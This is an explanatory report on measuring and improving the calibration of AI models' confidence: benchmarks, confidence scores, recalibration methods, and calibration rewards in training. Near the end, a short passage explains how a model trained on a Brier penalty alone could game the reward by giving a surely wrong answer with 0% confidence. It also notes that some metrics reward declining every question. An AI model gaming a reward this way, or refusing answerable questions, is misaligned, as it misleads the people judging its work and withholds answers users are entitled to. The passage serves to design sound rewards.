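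AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the sorting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example's 135 right and 65 wrong answers form 8,775 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 4,650 of them and ties in 2,725, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69. The system whose confidence is always 67.5% gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

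An operator with enough staff to review 50 answers a day can use AUROC to choose the confidence score that best ranks doubtful answers first for review. But AUROC doesn't measure how many errors go unreviewed. It depends only on the order of the scores, so changing them from 95%, 70% and 50% to 9%, 7% and 5% would leave it the same.

An operator setting an answering threshold needs a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers given (the risk) against coverage for every possible threshold. If the example system gives only the answers with 95% confidence, its coverage is 50% and its error rate is 20%. Adding the answers with 70% confidence raises coverage to 75% and the error rate to 23%. With all 200 answers, the error rate is 32.5%. No threshold brings the error rate below 20%, so an operator who can accept at most 10% needs a better confidence score or a better model.

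### What current models do when they lack an answer

The most recent public figures on abstention come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It covers six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and models must rely on memory, without web search or other tools. The current version dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy.

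The leaderboard's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declining costs nothing. The other main figure is the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. It differs from the share of all answers that are wrong because correct answers don't enter the formula.

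Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on the board, with slightly lower results at the next two settings down. The difference between accuracy and net score means that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. It does not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, meaning that it gives wrong answers more often than it declines to answer. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

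Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it is wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Its net score is outside the top three, and third place has 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 66%. It must therefore decline or only partly answer at least about a third of the questions.

Which of the two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. If each wrong answer cancelled two correct ones, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 55, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if its accuracy is above about 58%.

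Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. In spring 2026, the company listed a top accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. The questions have also become harder, so the gains are probably larger than these figures suggest. Training on leaked questions doesn't seem to explain the gains. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

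### How good stated confidence is

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model answers only when it should, but it doesn't collect confidence scores. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. Its 200 private, four-option questions are split equally between spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of single words from well-known books, and unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers ran each model three times. One volunteer with internet access also answered every question and had one minute for each.

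| Who answered | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The volunteer and the three models below had almost the same accuracy, but their Brier scores ranged from 0.105 to 0.213. Giving every Gemini 2.5 Pro answer a confidence score of 69.4% would have produced a Brier score of 0.212. Taken at face value, the model's own confidence scores did no better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and had little relation to whether the answer was right. It was one of the newest Google models in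 the study, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Forecasting questions gave a similar result for an earlier group of models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, about events after the models' training data ended. The models had similar accuracy, between 64% and 69%, but their ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. Only one had a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate, the forecasting version of always saying 67.5%.

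The best models in both studies have since had successors. Neither study shows how well the leading models of December 2026 state their confidence.

### Long answers and changing answers

Short questions with one right answer are easy to grade, but many users want long answers and ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, and had a language model add two follow-up questions to each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. In law, medicine and research, an automated judge picked out individual claims, opened the cited sources and checked that each source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In coding, the whole reply failed if its code tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

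Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had the lowest average failure rate, at 30.2% with web search. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. A true statement with the wrong source also counts as a failure, so the 30.2% rate doesn't mean that 30% of the model's statements were false.

Web search helped much more with finding real sources than with reporting them faithfully. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 39% to 7%. But the cited source still failed to support 30% of claims, down from 84%. One reason is that the models couldn't open many of the PDFs their searches found.

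When answers needed citations, errors became more common later in the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared in later replies. In coding, errors became less common, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. An operator whose users have long conversations should test whole conversations, since a test of first replies could miss either trend.

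Answers also change from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions on five criteria, including consistency. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

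In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about false claims online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, which suggests that the answers changed because of new search results and not because the model had changed. Others kept repeating the error. The Open Data Institute (ODI) also reports high levels of inconsistency in its test of questions about UK public services.

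An outsider who sees an answer change can't tell whether the cause was random sampling, new search results or an update to the product. Operators can tell only if they log the configuration and search results with each answer.

### How a measurement can mislead

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose one bin covers confidence scores from 90% to 100% and contains 100 answers. Fifty have a score of 91%, and 49 of those are right. The other fifty have a score of 99%, and 46 of those are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero, even though the answers with the higher score are less accurate. Splitting the bin at 95% gives a gap of 7 percentage points in each half.

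The method used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) can also change how models compare. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured an ECE 0.017 higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview than for Claude Opus 4.6 when they used ten equal bins. The difference was 0.056 with a smoothed version that avoids bins. Plotting accuracy against confidence is a useful check on any single number.

Grading errors matter most for the best systems. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. GPT-5-thinking with web search scores 95.1% on that test, so faulty questions could account for more than half of its remaining failures. They would also make a well-calibrated system look overconfident, since answers that are right 99% of the time would be graded as right only about 96% of the time.

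Automated judges make mistakes too. The judge in the same study agreed with human graders on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. If all the judge's mistakes went in the same direction, a measured failure rate of 30% could be 18% or 42%. The 87.9% figure comes from only ten responses, all to research questions.

Small samples produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. In the worked example, the 50% group got 20 of 50 answers right, but a perfectly calibrated system would get 20 or fewer right about one time in ten. In the 95% group, 80 right out of 100 is far too few to be explained by chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps don't cancel out. With 200 answers and the same confidence scores, a perfectly calibrated system would have a measured ECE of about 0.036 on average.

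Even the example system's advantage in Brier score over the system that always gives 67.5% could be luck, since the difference of 0.013 is about equal to its standard error. The published margins of error in Confidence Bench have a related weakness. They come from running the same 200 questions three times, so they show how much results vary between runs but not how much they would vary with another set of questions.

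Some measures reward refusing everything. A system that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0, close to the best models of November 2025. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current board at 8%, which probably doesn't reflect broad knowledge. Confidence Bench treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, to stop models from improving their scores by refusing hard questions. But refusing all 200 questions would still earn an average Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the 15 models. Evaluations should therefore report coverage alongside every error rate and count refusals of answerable questions separately.

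Test questions may also differ from the ones users ask. Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on the questions used to measure it. In Confidence Bench, a model can do well at separating its right answers from its wrong ones by recognizing unknowable questions and writing 25%. That skill is of little use on a help desk where all the questions look alike. Real users also rarely supply four options to choose from. The options may give hints, since models picked the right answer to unknowable questions far more often than one time in four.

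A model can be well calibrated on average and still give confidence scores that are inconsistent with one another. For example, the chance that someone was born in the 1980s can't be lower than the chance that they were born in 1984. Yet *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that seemingly well-calibrated models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

An operator can catch some of the miscalibration that an overall score hides by computing each measure separately for different kinds of question. Suppose a system assigns 67.5% confidence to every answer, and gets 90 of 100 billing questions and 45 of 100 legal questions right. Its overall expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but its confidence would be 22.5 percentage points too low on billing and 22.5 points too high on law.

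## Choosing and correcting a confidence score

The measures above work with any confidence score, but the operator still has to get one. The options vary in the computation they need, from a number the model has already computed to a score that requires ten extra answers and a second model to compare them.

Access to the model limits the choice of confidence score as much as cost does. A closed API lets customers use a model without holding a copy of it. All closed APIs return text, and some also return token probabilities, but activations are normally available only to someone who runs the model.

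### The probability of the answer's tokens

Token probabilities need no extra call and add no delay. Multiplying them together gives long answers low scores just because they are long. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore average over the $n$ tokens of the response:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i)\right)$$

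Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If a ten-token sentence states a year, and the model gives nine tokens a probability of 0.99 but the year only 0.3, the product is 0.27, close to the year's own probability, while the geometric mean is 0.88. Scoring only the tokens that contain the answer is better where possible.

In multiple-choice tests, a confidence score can be computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) uses the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. On 4,199 test questions, entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.77 for Qwen3-1.7B, two very small open models.

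This score is least trustworthy after reasoning, as the base models' results on MATH suggested. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same copy of Qwen3-8B. A higher answer probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

### Verbalised confidence

Asking the model to write a percentage next to its answer adds only a few tokens to the output and works through any API, but the percentage is much more useful from some models than from others. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asked five models from 2024 and 2025 about the contents of Wikipedia tables. They were right 66% to 76% of the time and stated an average confidence of 89% to 99.5%. GPT-4o wrote a number near 100% for almost every question,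 and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.52). Gemini 2.5 Flash was also overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.81.

Reasoning models have the same problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most scores fell on a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. A score that takes only three or four values is of little use to an operator.

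One variant ignores numbers and has a second model rate hedges such as "probably" and "might". Tao and colleagues found that these ratings beat both stated percentages and token probabilities across 80 models. But the rating requires an extra call, and some of the apparent success with small models was accidental, because the second model rated replies that broke the instructions as uncertain and many of those replies happened to be wrong.

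### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Here the model sees the question again with its own answer and must reply "True" or "False". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes the confidence from the model's scores for the two words, $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\ell_{\text{False}}-\ell_{\text{True}})}$$

If the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", the confidence is 88%. The call that checks the answer can start only when the answer is complete, but the model writes just one token, so the delay is short. For APIs that hide token probabilities, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version that makes several calls instead of one and counts how often the reply is "True".

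Phalod tested five small open models. On school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was 0.56 with length-averaged answer probabilities and 0.89 with the check. On questions about common misconceptions the gain was much smaller, from 0.59 to 0.67, and for TinyLlama the check cut AUROC from 0.56 to 0.36, which means it usually rated a wrong answer above a right one. A model that has learned a myth will tend to give a high score to its own answer repeating the myth.

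The wording of the check also matters. One rephrasing raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's result on the misconception questions from 0.55 to 0.62, moving it from below the answer-probability score to just above it. Phalod also found that the plain sum of log-probabilities, which needs no extra call, often did better than the check on those questions.

### A probe on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. The operator trains the probe on graded answers. Once trained, it adds almost no computation or delay, but it can't be used with closed models, because the operator can't access their activations, and the operator must retrain it whenever the model changes.

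In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes detected errors that varied from one sample to the next with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 when the training and test questions came from the same set. Probes usually do worse on questions that differ from their training set, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found with a similar classifier in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

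### Agreement among samples, and semantic entropy

To measure agreement, the system samples several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero and calculates the share that match the most common one. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 70%. This method works with any API that allows sampling. If the samples run in parallel, the delay is about that of the slowest one, but the operator still pays for the computing for all ten. If a product shows text as the model generates it, the user may finish reading before the score is ready.

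Comparing strings works for numbers and option letters but not for sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, first groups the samples by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. A language model checks this by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. Ten samples need 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if no two do, and each comparison tests implication in both directions.

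The score is the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of probability in group $c$. When token probabilities are unavailable, using the share of samples in each group instead works about as well, so the method can be used through a closed API.

Suppose ten samples give a bridge's opening year as 1932 seven times, 1930 twice and 1935 once. The groups contribute

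$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$$

If all ten samples give 1932, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because $\ln 1 = 0$. Ten different years would give the maximum entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Voss turns entropy into a confidence by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from one, which gives 65% for the split of 7, 2 and 1 and 100% for the single group. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same agreement as 7, 2 and 1, but its entropy is higher, at 0.94.

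Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of task and model, using open models from 2023. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed from token probabilities and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Much of its advantage over plain agreement disappears when answers are short. Voss grouped answers by exact match after tidying the format and got these AUROC values on TableBench, a harder set of table questions:

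| Score | Calls per question | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Agreement across four table formats | 4 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among five samples | 5 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy of five samples | 5 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

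The four-format version gives the model the same table as Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV and checks whether the answer stays the same. It uses four calls instead of five. The models are now old, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the exact values.

Extra calls to the model increase the computation needed for a confidence score. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that also take images, reports that semantic entropy with ten samples takes eleven times as much computation as a single answer, while asking the model whether its answer is true takes twice as much.

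Grouping answers by meaning can introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a British television service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The judge put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that semantic entropy can become harder to estimate when the judge's error rate depends on which two answers it is comparing, even if all those rates are known.

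### Errors that repeat in every sample

Agreement and semantic entropy depend only on how a model's sampled answers are spread. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.98, and a particular wrong answer to another question with the same probability. For each question, ten samples will all match about 82% of the time, and the answer then gets a perfect score whether it is right or wrong. Taking a hundred samples wouldn't help, because the spread is the same for both questions and more samples would only measure it more precisely.

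Tan and colleagues sorted errors by whether 15 samples all repeated them. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC values were:

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

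Semantic entropy's low result of 0.46 was almost guaranteed, because the researchers picked errors on which the samples agreed. The drop for the other scores is more informative, because token probabilities and self-checks don't measure agreement between samples but still lose much of their ability to detect these errors.

How often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer depends on the model and the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a set of 265,000 samples. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model, agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less and was slightly more accurate. Coding agents can also repeat their errors. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on 50 tasks, and GPT-5 consistently failed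 in the same way on 19 of them, with very similar wrong fixes from run to run.

Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. In Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match rose from 38% with reasoning off to 51% with it on. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but agreement between its samples is less useful for detecting those that remain.

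Questions about common misconceptions are the extreme case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on these questions and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the model's activations.

### A separate checking model

A second model can read the question and answer and judge whether the answer is right. Both models can be closed, since only text passes between them. The check takes one call after the answer is complete, and the delay depends on how long the checking model reasons.

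A second model can help because different models have different blind spots. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. They fed the first model's answer to the second and trained a probe on the second model's activations, rather than taking the more usual approach of asking for its opinion. The last row of the table above shows the result.

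Customers of closed models could use this method, because only the checking model has to be open. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the science questions, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.83 on repeated errors. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, which only read the answers, reached 0.87, and one on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.81.

A model used to check another model's answers will miss the errors they share. Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, at least among the smaller models. Newer and larger judges have the problem too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 items. Rewording the question is a poor safeguard, because in 77.7% of the cases where a judge was consistent but wrong, it gave the same wrong answer under all three rewordings.

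### Two attempts at a cheaper second opinion

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train a model to express the information from ten sampled answers as one stated confidence score. The model, Gemma 3 4B, stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers and had an AUROC of 0.55. Under a publicly preregistered plan, the model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Further training was meant to teach the model to state that target as its confidence.

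The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, and the model learned to write high numbers. AUROC fell to 0.51 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, results that called for stopping under the plan's rule.

Cacioli then removed the filter, which put the failed questions back in the training set. AUROC rose to 0.77 on new questions, better than the 0.70 from the entropy of the first token. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. However, the retrained model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. Overall accuracy still fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result needs repeating because it comes from one training run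 of one model, and Cacioli made the change after the planned test had failed.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a confidence score taken directly from the ten samples. Operators should not expect to match this, because the score is the number of correct samples, which can't be counted without the answer key. On 729 of the 2,000 training questions, all ten samples were wrong. Counting correct samples gives those questions a score of zero, but measuring agreement among the samples would give a high score to any question where the ten wrong answers matched.

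In November 2026, Khan and T tried a different shortcut. People who run small models locally often keep copies at several numerical precisions. An 8-bit copy answered each question. Khan and T then gave the same prompt to a coarser 6-bit copy and used the probability it assigned to the 8-bit copy's answer as the confidence score. The extra pass used about three quarters of the resources of a normal one.

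Measuring disagreement with a more coarsely rounded copy of the model added almost nothing to the entropy score, which needs no extra model runs. AUROC was 0.684, against 0.682 for entropy, on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 0.766 against 0.767 on the larger one. Adding random noise to the weights instead of rounding them more coarsely worked about as well, so there was no sign that lower precision itself was especially informative. Disagreement with a very coarse 3-bit copy was misleading, because that copy answered almost at random and disagreed most with confident answers.

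Moving the answer options by one position and asking again did much better, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.81 on the two models, but it required one full extra pass. In one example, the 8-bit copy gave 97% to a wrong answer about developed countries, and the 6-bit copy gave it 96%. After the options moved, the probability of that answer fell to 29%. Some repeated errors evidently come from a preference for a position, so moving the options can expose errors that repeating the same question can't. These results cover two tiny models on multiple-choice questions, with simulated rounding.

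### Correcting the score on held-out answers

Suppose answers with a score of 95% are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of 200 answers. The operator can correct the score without changing the model. This requires held-out data, meaning graded answers that were not used to build the score.

Three standard methods turn such graded answers into a rule for correcting new scores.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number $T$:

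$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The operator picks the $T$ that makes the observed outcomes most probable, which for the 200 answers is almost exactly 2. Dividing log-odds by 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 19 to 1 becomes 4.4 to 1, and 95% becomes 81%. A score of 50% stays at 50% for any $T$. Dividing by $T$ resembles applying a sampling temperature, but here it changes only the score, not the answers.

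Platt scaling replaces $1/T$ with a slope $a$ and adds a constant $b$, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. The best fit to the example is $a = 0.54$ and $b = -0.09$.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the correction, only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It fits the set of steps closest to the outcomes under that condition. If a group with higher scores is less accurate than the group below it, the method merges the two.

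| Raw score | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 59% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 48% | 40% |

Isotonic regression looks perfect in the table because it was tested on the same answers it was fitted to. The 40% figure comes from only 50 answers and has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the method may have partly fitted chance variation. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it is safer for a small set. With thousands of graded answers, isotonic regression can capture a relationship between confidence and accuracy that the other two methods miss. Either way, the operator needs a separate set of graded answers to check the result.

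Correction can almost completely repair a confidence score's calibration without making the score any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3.3-70B's verbalised confidence, Voss used these standard methods to cut the expected calibration error from 0.315 to below 0.05. AUROC stayed at 0.518, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, because rescaling the scores keeps the answers in the same order.

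Recalibration usually preserves the ranking, but isotonic regression creates ties when it merges groups, and Platt scaling reverses the order if the fitted slope is negative, as it might be for a score with an AUROC of 0.42. The correction needs new information to improve the ranking properly. Voss added table size and question complexity, which separate an easy lookup from a hard calculation when both score 85%, and AUROC rose to 0.62.

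A correction applies only to the configuration that produced its data. If less thinking lowers the accuracy of answers given with 95% confidence from 80% to 70%, the old correction still turns 95% into about 80%, and the system is overconfident again. Althoubi found that switching reasoning on in Qwen3-8B even reversed the meaning of the raw score. Two sizes of the same model can also need different corrections. Khan and T reduced the calibration error to 0.03 on the smaller Qwen3 model by correcting entropy alone, but the same method left an error of 0.07 on the larger one. Adding two more features of the option probabilities reduced the larger model's error to 0.02.

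A correction also depends on the mix of questions used to fit it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for accurate confidence, then compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A correction fitted on the easier set would have left confidence far too high on the harder one. Operators should log the raw score alongside the corrected one so that they can fit a new correction to new grades without rerunning every question.

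### Choosing by delay and access

The table lists the confidence score to try first, based on how long the user can wait after the answer and what the model's API returns.

| Extra delay allowed | Text only | Text and token probabilities | Activations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Verbalised confidence | Probability of the answer tokens, if no reasoning comes first | Probe |
| One more call | Checking model from another developer | Asking whether the answer is true, or asking again with the options moved | Probe, plus a probe on a second model |
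| Several full answers | Agreement for short answers, semantic entropy for sentences | The same | The same, plus a probe |

If repeated errors would do serious harm, agreement shouldn't be the only confidence score, even when there is plenty of time. A checking model or a probe at least has a chance of catching those errors.

Every candidate confidence score has to beat the one that needs no extra model calls, on the operator's own questions. If it doesn't, the extra calls may do more good elsewhere. Khan and T found that, for the same total computation, using entropy, which needs no extra calls, to choose which questions to send to the larger model gave 61.3% accuracy, while computing the option-order score first and sending fewer questions gave 56.7%.

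Combining scores sometimes helps. Voss raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B by adding agreement across table formats to agreement among samples. Althoubi trained a combination of six scores on one set of mathematics problems and found no gain on other question sets. An operator who fits a combination should therefore test it on questions from another week or another part of the service before paying to compute every score in it.

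## Training a model to state its uncertainty

Correcting a model's confidence score afterwards doesn't change what the model writes. A developer who controls the training can also change the writing, and two of the largest developers have published how they want their models to express uncertainty.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. It also discourages needless hedging. For example, the assistant should answer moral questions that have no real ambiguity "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". In August 2026 the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, OpenAI, 2026).

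Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, lists calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Anthropic also considers deliberately vague answers dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people. A model that declined every question would never give a confident wrong answer, which OpenAI ranks as the worst outcome, but it would fail Anthropic's standard.

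These documents describe goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a target, not a description of how models already behave. How closely a model meets these goals depends largely on what its training rewards.

### A reward that depends on stated confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. When a program can check the answer, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", which encourages guessing. An answer also gets the same score whether the model says it is 55% or 99% sure, so training does not reward the model for reporting doubt.

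Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual score. With $C$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = C - (q - C)^2$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected penalty is

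$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$. The expected penalty is therefore smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

For a true chance of 60%, the expected penalty is $(q - 0.6)^2 + 0.24$:

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
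| 60% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Saying 70% instead of 60% costs only 0.01, so the reward discourages large overstatements much more strongly than small ones.

A model trained on the penalty alone could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.24. The $C$ term in the reward removes this incentive to answer wrongly. When the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This always increases with $p$, from zero for the wrong answer to 0.36 for the 60% answer.

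Some penalties for bad forecasts don't work here, including the logarithmic score, another standard choice. Under that score, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.67 and a total expected reward of −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, still gets zero, which is a higher reward. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to other penalties of this kind if they are bounded, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

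### Results inside and outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then a short analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence in the answer.

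The researchers compared this with ordinary training on right and wrong answers and with a second model trained as a classifier to judge the first model's answers. They also tested all the models on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
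|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

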